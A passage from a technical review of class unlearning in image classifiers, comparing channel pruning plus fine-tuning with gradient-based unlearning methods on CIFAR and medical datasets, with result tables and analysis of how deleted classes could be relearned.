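| w, b and v | No gradients, unit stays off | No gradients, unit stays off |
| v only | v gets a gradient, old detector returns | v gets a gradient, old detector returns |
| w and b | No gradients, unit stays off | w and b get gradients, unit learns anew |
| w and v, leaving b positive | v gets a gradient, then w and b | v gets a gradient, then w and b |

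The last row can easily happen by accident in a network with batch normalisation. Suppose the operator zeroes a filter and the next layer's weights on its output map, but forgets the shift β. During training, the mean and variance of an all-zero output are both zero, so the normalised output is exactly β. If β is positive, ReLU passes it on. The next layer's weights then get a gradient of g·β, and once they have moved from zero, the filter gets a gradient too. Evci and colleagues warn that batch normalisation greatly magnifies gradients when all its inputs are zero, so the filter's first steps may be large.

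Forgetting to zero the batch-norm shift β also affects the network before any further training. At inference, a channel with a zeroed filter outputs β − γμ/√(σ² + ε), which may be positive. If it is, the supposedly deleted channel sends the next layer the same constant signal for every image, unless the operator has also zeroed that layer's weights for the channel.

*Soft Filter Pruning for Accelerating Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (He, Kang and colleagues, 2018) deliberately uses such revivals. It sets the filters with the smallest weights to zero after each pass through the training data, then continues to train all the filters, and the zeroed ones become nonzero again. The derivation above implies that a channel in a ReLU network shouldn't recover if everything belonging to it is zero. These filters probably recover because the method zeroes only the filter and leaves the normalisation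 shift and the next layer's weights in place.

An operator who masks a channel should zero its filter, bias, normalisation scale and shift, and the slice of the next layer's weights that multiplies its output. The operator should also reset the optimiser's state, because an optimiser with momentum keeps moving a weight for a while after its gradient reaches zero.

Someone who wants the channel back can still retrain it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* that zeroed weights stayed at zero under most unlearning methods, so they replaced the zeros with nonzero values before training. Their update rule multiplies the weights by the mask at every step, which would keep the masked weights at zero whatever their gradients were. But someone who downloads a masked network can leave out that multiplication.

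### How much room remains

It might seem that deleting the truck channels also takes away the capacity to recognise trucks. The number of remaining weights makes this unlikely. A convolutional layer with n input channels and m filters of size 3 × 3 has 9nm weights. If the operator removes a fraction r of the channels in every layer, the layer loses that fraction of both its inputs and its filters, and the number of weights becomes

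9 · (1 − r)n · (1 − r)m = (1 − r)² · 9nm.

At the settings Wang and colleagues used, deleting channels leaves about 90% of the convolutional weights for r = 0.05, 81% for r = 0.10 and 72% for r = 0.15. The first layer loses less because it keeps all three colour channels of the input image. Deleting channels only inside the residual blocks removes either inputs or filters from a layer, but not both, so the layer keeps 95% of its weights at r = 0.05.

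The standard 20-layer ResNet has 267,696 convolutional weights, in layers of 16, 32 or 64 channels. Removing 5% of each layer's channels, rounded to the nearest whole channel, deletes one, two or three channels respectively and leaves 241,020 weights.

He and colleagues tested networks of this design on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 92.20% for the full network, 92.24% with 10% of the filters removed, and 90.83% with 30% removed. So a slightly narrower network has enough capacity for ten classes. But their networks could use the full width during training and became narrow only at the end, so the experiment doesn't show that a network that is narrow from the start can learn ten classes.

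Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, built networks in the shapes that pruning produces and trained them from random weights. On CIFAR-10, a full VGG-16 scored 93.63%, while a narrower one with 64% fewer weights scored 93.78% when trained with the same total computation. A full ResNet-56 scored 93.14%, and a narrower one with about 14% fewer weights scored 93.05%.

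*Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* had earlier reported that the same narrow ResNet-56 had an error of 8.69% when trained from random weights and 6.94% when it kept the weights left by pruning. It suggested that small networks may be hard to train. Liu and colleagues got better results from random weights, partly by training for longer. The disagreement hardly matters for class removal, because even with an error of 8.69%, the network learned to classify more than nine out of ten pictures correctly across all ten classes.

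Liu and colleagues also point out that when the operator fixes the fraction of channels to remove in each layer, the pruned network has the same shape whichever channels are removed. A classifier that has lost its truck channels has the same shape as one that has lost its ship channels, so the lost capacity is not specific to trucks. If the operator removes so much that the network has too little capacity left, the shortage will affect the other classes too. This could happen with small networks or with the method of Tai and colleagues, which leaves only about a quarter of the convolutional weights.

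Deleting the channel destroys the cargo-bed filter, which the network learned from thousands of truck pictures. To learn trucks again, the network must build something equivalent from the features that remain, such as outlines and wheels. Only experiments that retrain pruned networks can show how long that takes.

Deleting the class's output doesn't prevent this either. The final layer has one row of weights per class, so in the pruned 20-layer ResNet the truck row has 61 weights and a bias. Anyone can append a new row of the same length, and unlike a hidden unit, it can even start at zero, because the error depends directly on its output. If h is the list of 61 features the network computes for a truck picture and p is the probability it gives to "truck", the gradient of the cross-entropy error for the new row is (p − 1)·h. With ten classes, p might start near 0.1, and a learning rate of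 0.1 would then change the row from zero to 0.09·h in one step. The row starts learning at once because the features are almost never all zero.

Adding hidden channels takes a little more work but can restore the full width. Evci and colleagues trained a network to imitate another network on artificial data. It grew from 25 hidden units to 50 during training and ended with about the same training error as one that started with 50. In a smaller test, a network that grew from 5 units to 10 did somewhat worse than one that started with 10. Regrowing a network is therefore not always as good as never shrinking it, but the truck classifier has lost only a few channels per layer, and the results of Liu and colleagues suggest that it doesn't need them.

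### Traces in what survives

Deletion removes the weights in d completely, but the weights in k were also trained partly on truck pictures. The choice of which weights to keep may depend on those pictures too. Xiao and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 once with all its training data and once with 5% of the data removed, masking 60% of the weights each time. Only about 58% of the masked positions were the same. When they pruned whole channels, the channels removed also differed clearly between the two cases. They conclude that the removed data had influenced which weights survived, and that forgetting the data properly means correcting this choice as well.

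The 58% overlap is weaker evidence than it appears. If two masks each cover a random 60% of the weights, on average 60% of the positions in one will also be in the other. The two prunings were thus about as similar as two unrelated masks. Different starting weights or a different order of pictures could have caused this low overlap without any change in the data. Comparing two runs on identical data would help separate these explanations, but the main text of the paper doesn't include such a comparison.

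Xiao and colleagues propose a remedy called un-pruning. It reactivates the masked weights, runs an existing unlearning method on the whole network, restores some of the weights that have become largest, and prunes the network back to its original sparsity. They compare the network with one retrained and pruned without the removed data. At 60% sparsity, the divergence between the two was 19.68 before un-pruning and between 16.85 and 19.68 afterwards, depending on the unlearning method. Only one of the six methods brought it below 19. These experiments removed a random tenth of the data and kept all the classes, so they don't show how well un-pruning would work for removing a whole class, such as trucks.

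When an operator prunes channels to remove a class such as trucks, the forget data affects which channels survive, because the channels are scored using truck pictures. How much of this is visible in the model file depends on the method. If the method removes the same fraction of channels from every layer, the pruned network has the same shape whichever class is removed, as Liu and colleagues observed. Methods that compare channels across the whole network may delete ten channels from one layer and none from another. Anyone who knows the original design can then see which layers lost the most, which gives a faint clue about the forgotten class but reveals none of the deleted weights.

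Zeros left in place can be much more informative. *Roots Beneath the Cut* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a study of image generators, found that the positions of masked weights carry enough information to raise average accuracy on erased concepts from 8% to 54% without data or retraining. A released model should therefore not contain recognisable zeros.

Zhang and colleagues' result concerns weights set to zero inside layers that keep their original shape. It doesn't extend directly to physically deleted channels, because the remaining weights close up and the file no longer marks where the missing ones were. They didn't test that case, so their work doesn't prove that deletion is safe either. If the operator deletes filters from a residual block but leaves the shortcut alone, the file still shows which channels are missing, because it has to list the remaining positions or fill the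 empty ones with zeros. Deleting the same position from every layer in the group avoids this.

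## Restoring accuracy on the retained classes

Deleting the truck channels from the 20-layer ResNet made it fail on trucks, but also reduced its accuracy on the nine retained classes to about 21%. To restore that accuracy, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the network on pictures of the retained classes, using the normal training procedure. Retained accuracy rose to 86.40%, slightly above the 86.33% of the retrained reference.

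Fine-tuning makes the network usable again. It also makes a forget accuracy of 0% harder to interpret, because a network trained long enough without truck images tends to stop predicting "truck" even if it was never pruned.

### How far accuracy falls and recovers

Wang and colleagues tested eight networks on each of two datasets. The table gives retained accuracy for two of the networks.

| Network and dataset | Original | After pruning | After fine-tuning | Retrained reference |
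|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 83.33% | 20.79% | 86.40% | 86.33% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 83.53% | 11.11% | 89.72% | 89.62% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 50.01% | 5.38% | 57.17% | 57.11% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 52.15% | 1.02% | 58.78% | 58.96% |

Across all eight networks, pruning reduced accuracy on the retained classes to between 11.11% and 22.19% on CIFAR-10, and between 1.02% and 5.38% on CIFAR-100. After fine-tuning, every network came within 1.05 percentage points of its retrained reference, and fourteen of the sixteen results were slightly above it. In the networks Wang and colleagues checked class by class, no class differed from the reference by more than 0.59 points, so the average did not hide a badly damaged class in those networks.

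The lowest retained-class accuracies after pruning are at chance level. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks scored exactly 11.11%, which is what a network would score if it labeled every image as the same one of the nine retained classes. Such a network would also score 0% on trucks, so low forget accuracy straight after pruning doesn't show that the pruning was selective.

Wang and colleagues read the near-zero CIFAR-100 figures more favourably. They argue that because the networks still recovered quickly, the pruning must have removed the channels most relevant to the forget class. But the pruned networks had stopped recognising almost everything, which is weak evidence that the removed channels were the ones most relevant to that class.

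They also removed pairs of classes from the 20-layer ResNet, pruning twice and then fine-tuning once. For aeroplanes and trucks, accuracy on the other eight classes fell from 83.01% to 24.57% after the first pruning, rose to 32.41% after the second and reached 87.12% after fine-tuning, compared with 87.29% for the reference. For the other two pairs, final accuracy was also within 0.2 percentage points of their references.

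### Why accuracy can end higher than it began

One reason a network with fewer channels can be more accurate than the original is that its task is easier. For example, if the truck class has been removed, the network can no longer mistake a car for a truck.

Removing the truck class leaves one fewer wrong label to choose, which could explain much of the three-point gain on CIFAR-10. The original 20-layer ResNet mislabelled 16.67% of the retained pictures. Each picture had nine possible wrong labels, so if the errors were spread evenly, about 1.85% of the pictures were wrongly called trucks. The true figure may be higher because cars and trucks look alike. On CIFAR-100, which has 99 possible wrong labels, the same rough calculation gives only about 0.5 points, but accuracy rose by more than seven.

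Most of the CIFAR-100 gain must therefore come from the extra training. The original CIFAR-10 network also had room to improve, since its accuracy over all ten classes was about 84% and He and colleagues trained a network of the same design to over 90%.

So the rise from 83.33% to 86.40% is no evidence that pruning helps the other classes. Testing that would require fine-tuning the unpruned network for the same number of rounds on the same nine classes. Wang and colleagues compared their method only with full retraining and a gradient-based method that uses Fisher information, and neither comparison tests this.

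### Why a few channels do so much damage

The obvious explanation for the drop is that the truck class shares channels with other classes. *Federated Model Synchronization for Diagnostic Redefinition through a Novel Selective Parameter Unlearning* (Kundalwal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) criticizes channel pruning in general for degrading performance on the classes that should remain. The paper focuses on medical classifiers, where a hospital may need to remove an outdated diagnosis without making the classifier worse at the others.

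The experiments on pairs of classes show that removing one class can nearly eliminate accuracy on another, even when the two have little in common. After the first pruning for aeroplanes and trucks, accuracy on the two classes together was 2.10%. Each class supplies half of those pictures, so accuracy on the class not yet targeted was at most 4.20%. For aeroplanes and dogs, the same limit was 0.50%.

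Shared features probably don't fully explain the lost accuracy on the retained classes. The pruned network still normalises with the old means and variances, which adds errors in every layer, and these build up through the network. Repairing some of this damage should take little compute. The operator can update the stored means and variances by running images from the retained classes through the network in training mode, without labels or any changes to the weights.

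Recovering the rest of the accuracy requires training, but the network retains most of what it learned. Tai and colleagues tested how much the surviving weights help by pruning half the channels of a ResNet-18 and then training the smaller network. It reached 93.01% accuracy on test pictures when training started from the surviving weights, compared with 89.15% when it started from new random weights and used a similar amount of computing time. This experiment used half of the training pictures from all ten classes, but the advantage should be similar when one class is missing.

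Results from Kundalwal and colleagues, who criticize pruning for lowering accuracy on the retained classes, also suggest that fine-tuning largely restores it. They removed the class "debris" from a network trained on PathMNIST, a collection of microscope images of nine types of colon tissue. The original network scored 85.9% on the retained classes, and the network whose channels were pruned using the TF-IDF score reached 86.0% after five rounds of fine-tuning.

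### How much to prune

Pruning a larger fraction of channels removes more of the network's ability to recognize the forget class, but leaves more accuracy to restore on the retained classes. Wang and colleagues give no rule for choosing the fraction. Since deleting 5% of the channels reduced some networks to chance accuracy, an operator might want to start lower. In the 20-layer ResNet there is little room to do so, because 5% of a 16-channel layer is already a single channel. Deleting less would mean leaving some layers unpruned.

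Kundalwal and colleagues avoid this limit by zeroing individual weights. When they removed two tissue classes at once, muscle and stroma, zeroing 1% of the weights left a forget accuracy of 3.15% and a retained accuracy of 86.75%. Zeroing 2% lowered retained accuracy by more than four points, to 82.32%, and forget accuracy by about one point, to 1.94%. The change in forget accuracy is within the variation between their three runs.

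Fine-tuning can still repair a network that has lost a much larger fraction of its channels, if the original network is big enough. Tai and colleagues removed a tenth of the training images at random, retrained a ResNet-18 without them, and then pruned and fine-tuned it. Test accuracy was 95.34% with no pruning, 94.75% with 30% of the channels removed, 93.74% with 50% and 91.34% with 70%. The network with 70% removed kept about 1 million of its 11 million weights. A small network has less spare capacity, and these accuracies were measured after long fine-tuning, so they are little guide to what an operator could recover in only a few rounds.

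### When to fine-tune, and for how long

Wang and colleagues fine-tune until accuracy on the retained classes reaches a target. With images spread evenly across the devices, this took 113 rounds on CIFAR-10, far fewer than full retraining. The retrained reference's accuracy is a natural target, but an operator who prunes to avoid retraining won't have that reference. The next best target is the original network's accuracy on the retained classes, though this may be too low, as it was here.

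The evidence for pruning in stages, with training in between, is weak. When Tai and colleagues replaced one round with two, five or ten shorter ones, the average gap to the reference rose from 0.06 points to between 0.31 and 0.41. Full-length rounds might do better but would require more training.

Training the network before pruning can also limit the damage. Tai and colleagues first train it for 100 passes through the data with a penalty on large weights, which is strongest for the groups of weights most involved with the pictures to be forgotten. The penalty pushes those weights towards zero, so deleting them changes the output less. After the deletion, they train the network for another 100 passes.

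During fine-tuning, they also occasionally take a step that increases the error on the forget pictures. When removing one of ten classes, they take 900 steps on retained pictures for every step on forget pictures. The forget steps stop permanently once the error on the forget pictures reaches that of guessing evenly among all the classes, which for ten classes is ln 10, or about 2.30. Without a limit like this, the forget steps could keep damaging features that other classes need.

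The order of the steps also affects retained accuracy. Tai and colleagues removed one class from a ResNet-18 by combining ordinary pruning with SFRon, a gradient-based unlearning method. Retained accuracy was 93.60% when they ran SFRon first and then pruned and fine-tuned, and 91.94% when they ran SFRon last, compared with 94.27% for the reference model. When the two methods are combined, fine-tuning should probably come last.

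### When retained pictures are scarce or unevenly spread

Fine-tuning needs pictures of all the retained classes. If there are only a few of each, the network can learn to label them perfectly and still do badly on new ones, so the operator should set some aside for testing.

In Wang and colleagues' simulation of federated learning, fine-tuning took more rounds and ended at lower accuracy when classes were spread unevenly across devices. On CIFAR-10, it took 113 rounds and ended at 80.13% accuracy on the retained classes when every device had a similar mix of classes, but took 181 rounds and ended at 66.87% when each device held a single class. On CIFAR-100, the number of rounds rose from 110 to 235 and accuracy fell from 50.34% to 39.45%. Even the figures for evenly spread data are lower than those in the earlier table, so only the trend is worth comparing.

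Training on a device that holds only frog images pushes the network towards answering "frog" for every image, because the device has no other classes to distinguish frogs from. The server then has to average this update with similarly skewed updates from other devices. Pruning probably didn't cause the accuracy loss, since the Fisher method, which deletes no channels, lost about as much.

Uneven data can also weaken the removal if each device does its own pruning. In Kundalwal and colleagues' method, each hospital zeroes the 1% of weights that matter most to its own forget pictures, fine-tunes the network for five passes through its retained pictures and sends the result to a server, which averages the networks. A hospital with no forget pictures zeroes nothing. If nine hospitals out of ten zero a weight and the tenth keeps it, the average still contains a tenth of the old value, apart from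 any changes during fine-tuning. This did little visible harm in their test, where one of ten clients had no debris pictures and forget accuracy ended at 1.9%. But a method that leaves a fraction of the old weights in the released model loses the main advantage of deletion. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by having the server delete the same channels for every device.

### Methods that do less damage

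Zeroing single weights seems to leave less to repair. Kundalwal and colleagues score each weight by multiplying it by its gradient on the forget pictures and averaging the result over ten repeats, each with a different random set of weights switched off. They report F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On PathMNIST, F1 on the retained classes fell from 0.86–0.88 in the original network to 0.82–0.84 after zeroing, then rose to 0.88–0.90 after one round of fine-tuning. The initial drop was far smaller than in the CIFAR experiments, though the pictures also differ.

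Their method was less successful on chest X-rays. The four diagnoses they tried to remove still had F1 scores of 0.25 to 0.34, compared with 0.32 to 0.38 after TF-IDF channel pruning and zero after retraining. In all four cases, fine-tuning on the other diagnoses slightly raised the score of the removed one, for example from 0.21 to 0.25 for lung opacity. This may be because the published algorithm sets the weights to zero and then fine-tunes the whole network without holding them at zero, so they can change again, which couldn't happen if the channels were deleted.

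Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, use the opposite rule and choose weights that hardly change when the remaining devices train, on the theory that such weights matter little to the retained data and are more likely to hold details memorised from the data to be forgotten. They reset these weights to random values and fine-tune the network. Resetting 40% of the weights gave results close to retraining in about half the time, while resetting 60% or more took nearly as long as retraining. On CIFAR-100, with data spread evenly across devices, the repaired network scored 63.33% on test images and the retrained one scored 62.29%.

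That experiment removed one device's pictures and kept every class, so it doesn't show how well the rule would find truck channels. The rule might find some, because a channel that responds only to trucks gets little training from pictures of other things. It would also select many weights that have no particular function.

An operator with no retained pictures can't fine-tune, so they have to avoid the damage in the first place. *UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this case that needs only pictures of the forget class, without labels or gradients. It finds the units in the late layers that respond most to those pictures, slightly weakens their strongest connections, and repeats this for up to 20 rounds. In tests on ResNet-18, retained accuracy stayed within 2.5 points of retraining, even with few forget pictures. Two earlier methods that also weaken weights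 lost up to 86 points on some classes when run with settings meant for a full set of forget pictures. The drawback of UnAct's gentler approach is that the weakened connections stay in the model file.

### Why 0% forget accuracy proves little after fine-tuning

Training without trucks suppresses the truck output directly. Suppose the network assigns probability p to "truck" for a picture of a frog. The gradient of the error with respect to the truck row of the last layer's weights is p·h, where h is the list of features that layer receives. In a ResNet these features come from a ReLU, so they are never negative, and a plain gradient step can only lower the truck row's weights or leave them unchanged. With p = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on a feature with value 2 falls by 0.02. Truck pictures share many features with the other classes, so their truck score falls too, while the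 channels that detect cargo beds may hardly change.

The effect depends on p. A well-trained network gives "truck" almost no probability on a picture of a frog, so the steps are tiny. This fits the results of Kundalwal and colleagues, who fine-tuned an unpruned network for one round on data without debris. The F1 score for debris fell only from 0.85 to 0.83. A freshly pruned network is much less accurate and presumably gives "truck" a higher probability on many pictures, so the suppression would be faster. When Kundalwal and colleagues zeroed a random 1% of the weights instead, accuracy on debris ended at 23.3%, down from 84.6%. Some of that drop was general damage, since accuracy on the retained classes was only 71.1%.

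Enough fine-tuning can reduce accuracy on a class to zero without any pruning. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023) includes fine-tuning alone as a baseline on CIFAR-20, which sorts the CIFAR-100 pictures into 20 broad classes. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on "electrical devices" from 82.26% to 0%. But a membership test, which uses a network's outputs to predict whether a picture was in its training data, gave 30.37%, compared with 8.91% for the retrained network. Fine-tuning also lowered retained accuracy from 82.56% to 73.19%, so more training doesn't always help the other classes.

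Which channels are pruned may make no difference to this measure. Tai and colleagues included a ResNet-18 that they pruned only to make it smaller, with no unlearning step. After fine-tuning, it scored 0% on the forget class and 94.72% on the retained classes. Its average gap to the reference was 0.15 points, compared with 0.14 for their own method, which was designed to find the weights that matter to the forget class. All eight methods they compared scored 0% on the forget class, including one that scored only 41.74% on the retained classes. Wei and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning alone was sufficient when the forgotten and remaining data share no information.

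Knowledge of a removed class can remain in the network. The 2023 survey *Machine Unlearning* notes that when a network loses an old skill while training on a new one, known as catastrophic forgetting, its accuracy falls but information about the old data may still be accessible in the weights. Lee (2025), in *ESC Erasing Space Concept for Knowledge Deletion*, fitted linear classifiers to the features of unlearned networks and found that networks treated with existing methods still retained knowledge of the forgotten data.

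To help judge what the pruning contributed, an operator can make a second copy of the original network, delete the same number of channels from each layer at random, and fine-tune it and the pruned copy on the same pictures for the same time. If the random copy also ends at 0% on trucks, the pruned copy's 0% is not evidence that it lost the right channels.

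## What pruning costs compared with gradient-based unlearning

An operator can also leave every channel in place and train the network until it stops recognising trucks. Most methods that do this minimise a sum of two errors, one that falls as the network forgets trucks and one that falls as it improves on the nine retained classes. The methods differ mainly in how they define forgetting, and they vary widely in speed and in the damage they do. Pruning can therefore look fast or slow, and more or less damaging, depending on which method a study compares it with.

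### How the gradient-based methods work

Gradient ascent runs training backwards. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, describe it as adding the gradients of the forget pictures back to the weights:

θ ← θ + η∇L_f(θ).

Here θ is the weights, η is the learning rate and L_f is the network's error on truck pictures. Some papers call this the negative gradient method. If the network gives a truck picture the probability p of being a truck, the error is −ln p, and its slope with respect to the truck output is p − 1. At p = 0.99 the slope is −0.01, so the first steps change little. At p = 0.01 it is −0.99, about a hundred times steeper. The error can keep rising without limit, so the method has no natural stopping point. The updates are therefore strongest once the network has already stopped recognizing trucks, and they keep changing weights that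 other classes use.

Random relabelling avoids this by giving the network a target it can reach. As *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) describes it, each truck picture gets a random label from the retained classes, and training continues as usual. If the nine labels come up equally often, the average error on a truck picture is

−(1/9) Σ ln p_c, with the sum running over the nine retained classes.

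This is lowest when every retained class has a probability of 1/9. A retrained network would probably classify most trucks as cars instead. A variant called Boundary Shrink comes closer to that behavior. According to *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (2026), it labels each picture with the nearest wrong class, which it finds by perturbing the picture.

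SCRUB uses two copies of the network. The teacher is the original and never changes. The student starts as a copy and learns to agree with the teacher on retained pictures and to disagree with it on trucks. If p₀ stands for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's, the student minimises

−ln p(correct label) + KL(p₀‖p) on retained pictures, and −KL(p₀‖p) on truck pictures.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The full method also gives each term a weight. The truck term has no lower limit, so it can do the same kind of damage as gradient ascent. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) applies the truck term only during the first two passes through the data in its experiments.

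SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, restricts random relabelling to the weights that matter most to trucks. It sets mᵢ = 1 if |∂L_f/∂θᵢ| is above a threshold and mᵢ = 0 otherwise, then trains with

θ ← θ − η · m ⊙ ∇L_relabel(θ),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Choosing weights this way resembles scoring channels by gradient, except that SalUn retrains the weights it finds and pruning deletes them.

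Newton methods try to jump straight to the retrained weights. Suppose a network had a single weight, now at 3.5, and its error on the retained pictures were 2(w − 3)². The slope at 3.5 is 2 and the curvature is 4, so subtracting 2/4 moves the weight exactly to the minimum at 3. The Fisher method, as Wang and colleagues write it, does this for all the weights at once and adds noise:

w′ = w − F⁻¹Δ + σF^(−1/4)b.

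Δ is the gradient on the retained pictures, b is random noise and σ sets the strength of the noise. F is the Fisher information matrix, used in place of the curvature. For a single weight, F = 16 would halve the noise and F = 1/16 would double it, so most of the noise goes to weights that the retained classes hardly depend on.

A related method, influence unlearning, uses the gradient on the forget pictures and adds the step instead of subtracting it. The two steps agree if the original network is at a minimum of its total error, because the gradients on the retained and forget pictures cancel there. Both steps work well only where the error is close to a parabola, which a deep network's error generally isn't. They are also hard to compute exactly. The full matrix for a ResNet-18 with 11.17 million weights would have about 125 trillion entries, so practical versions approximate it.

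### Pruning and the Fisher method

Wang and colleagues compared pruning with the Fisher method by removing the last class from a 20-layer ResNet in their federated simulation.

| Dataset | Classes across devices | Method | Rounds | Forget accuracy | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Even | Pruning | 113 | 0% | 80.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | Even | Fisher | 610 | 22.47% | 80.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | One class per device | Pruning | 181 | 0% | 66.87% |
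| CIFAR-10 | One class per device | Fisher | 1,110 | 19.10% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | Even | Pruning | 110 | 0% | 50.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | Even | Fisher | 700 | 15.33% | 49.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | One class per device | Pruning | 235 | 0% | 39.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | One class per device | Fisher | 1,190 | 17.09% | 38.32% |

Pruning needed about a fifth or a sixth as many rounds as the Fisher method, removed the class completely and kept slightly more accuracy on the others. Wang and colleagues point out that the Fisher step needs the gradient and curvature over all the data, while the server receives information from only some devices. That may be why the Fisher method took longer when the classes were unevenly spread, but it doesn't explain the incomplete forgetting on CIFAR-10, where forget accuracy was 22.47% with an even spread, 28.54% with an intermediate one and 19.10% with the most uneven. Their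 other explanation, that a single linear correction suits a deep network poorly even with unbiased data, fits these numbers better.

The Fisher method is also a slow baseline. Jia and colleagues timed several methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with all the data on one computer. Full retraining took 43.23 minutes, the Fisher method 38.91, influence unlearning 3.25, fine-tuning 2.52 and gradient ascent 0.33. Pruning needs a fifth as many rounds as the Fisher method, but that doesn't show it is faster than gradient-based unlearning in general.

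Wang and colleagues report that pruning was 8.9 to 11.0 times as fast as full retraining for ResNets on CIFAR-10, and 7.9 to 9.1 times as fast for VGG networks. On CIFAR-100, it was 9.9 times as fast for ResNets and 8.4 times as fast for VGG networks. The speed-up was larger for deeper networks. Removing two classes at once was still 8.7 to 10.6 times as fast as retraining. These runs used a different training procedure from those in the table, so multiplying 113 rounds by 8.9 would not give the number of rounds that retraining needs.

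### Pruning and faster methods

*Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning* (Gong, Yang and Tang, 2025) compared TF-IDF pruning with two faster methods. Error-maximising noise injection uses noise designed to damage the network's ability to recognise the forget class, then repairs its performance on the other classes. Selective Synaptic Dampening uses Fisher information to find weights that matter much more to the forget class than to the others, and shrinks them. It calculates gradients but takes no training steps, so it is closer to soft pruning than to gradient-based unlearning. The results below are for one class removed from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

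| Method | Forget accuracy | Retained accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 0% | 92.29% | 4,361 s |
| TF-IDF pruning and fine-tuning | 0% | 92.10% | 873 s |
| Noise injection and repair | 9.76% | 91.80% | 322 s |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 4.37% | 89.30% | 22 s |

In all nine combinations of three networks and three datasets, pruning was the most accurate of the three approximate methods and by far the slowest. It always reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% and kept accuracy on the retained classes within 0.6 points of retraining. Noise injection left retained accuracy 0.5 to 4.8 points below retraining, and dampening left it 0.9 to 6.4 points below.

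In seven of the nine combinations, pruning took almost exactly a fifth or a quarter as long as retraining. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, for example, it took 1,101.95 seconds against 4,407.80. This suggests that Gong and colleagues fixed the length of fine-tuning in advance as a share of full training, so the ResNet-18 in the table may not have needed all 873 seconds. Wang and colleagues stopped once accuracy reached a target, which may partly explain why their speed-ups are about twice as large.

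The methods also got very different amounts of training, since the pruned network was fine-tuned for a long time on the retained classes and the dampened network was not fine-tuned at all. Fine-tuning the dampened network for 850 seconds might have closed most of the accuracy gap, and would probably have lowered forget accuracy too. Gong and colleagues' membership test scored 0% for retraining and TF-IDF pruning, 4.2% for dampening and 13.9% for noise injection. They suggest that the first two scored lower because both involve long training on retained data.

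### Comparing networks of the same size

Gradient-based unlearning doesn't shrink a network, so comparisons with pruning usually involve networks of different sizes. Tai and colleagues avoided this by removing the same share of channels under every method. The table gives their averages for removing one class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with half the channels removed. Forget accuracy was 0% in every row.

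| Method | Retained accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained, then pruned | 94.27% | 2,241 s |
| Pruned and fine-tuned, with no unlearning step | 94.72% | 989 s |
| PruneForget | 93.86% | 984 s |
| SFRon, then pruned and fine-tuned | 93.60% | 1,074 s |
| Un-pruning | 92.75% | 937 s |
| Pruned and fine-tuned, then SFRon | 91.94% | 1,078 s |
| LLM-Eraser | 76.69% | 1,512 s |

The network with no unlearning step kept the most accuracy. Its output probabilities were also slightly closer to the retrained network's than PruneForget's were (KL divergence of 0.25 against 0.28). Adding SFRon, a gradient-based method, lowered retained accuracy by one to three points without improving forget accuracy, which was already zero. When Tai and colleagues removed five classes instead of one, plain pruning and PruneForget again tied, with an average gap of 0.07 points from the reference.

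When the pictures to be forgotten were a random tenth of the training set, PruneForget's average gap from the reference was 0.01 points, compared with 0.43 for plain pruning. Fine-tuning on the remaining pictures can't suppress a class that is still in the data, so a method that targets particular pictures can help more in this case. For removing whole classes, these results give little reason to use anything beyond pruning and fine-tuning.

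The time saved depends heavily on how long the original training took. For the ResNet-18, PruneForget took 44% as long as retraining and pruning. For an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, it took 26,254 seconds compared with 398,622 seconds, or about 7% as long.

Halving the channels cut the ResNet-18 from 11.17 million weights to 2.80 million and reduced the computation per picture to about a quarter. The network saves this computation on every picture it classifies, so for a busy service the saving could matter more than the one-off computation needed for unlearning. But an operator can get the same saving by using a gradient-based method first and pruning afterwards, as the SFRon result shows. TF-IDF pruning at 5% saves much less, because it leaves about 90% of the convolutional weights.

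### How accurate gradient-based methods are now

Dehghani and colleagues published results for ten approximate unlearning methods on ResNet-18 in September 2026. The table gives accuracy after unlearning and before any attempt to bring the class back, averaged over the classes they removed.

| Method | Retained, CIFAR-10 | Forget, CIFAR-10 | Retained, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 95.19% | 0% | 80.19% |
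| DELETE | 94.97% | 0% | 77.28% |
| Fine-tuning only | 94.73% | 0% | 79.13% |
| SCRUB | 94.30% | 0% | 71.13% |
| SalUn | 94.21% | 8.41% | 77.17% |
| Boundary Shrink | 92.03% | 12.98% | 69.31% |
| Negative gradient | 90.12% | 7.52% | 72.63% |

DELETE, the distillation method introduced in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, came within 0.22 points of retraining on CIFAR-10 while reducing forget accuracy to zero. Negative gradient lost five points and still left some accuracy on the forgotten class. The ranking changes on CIFAR-100, so an operator who relies on CIFAR-10 results alone could easily choose a poor method. On CIFAR-100, SCRUB fell nine points below the reference, and plain fine-tuning did better than every other approximate method in the table.

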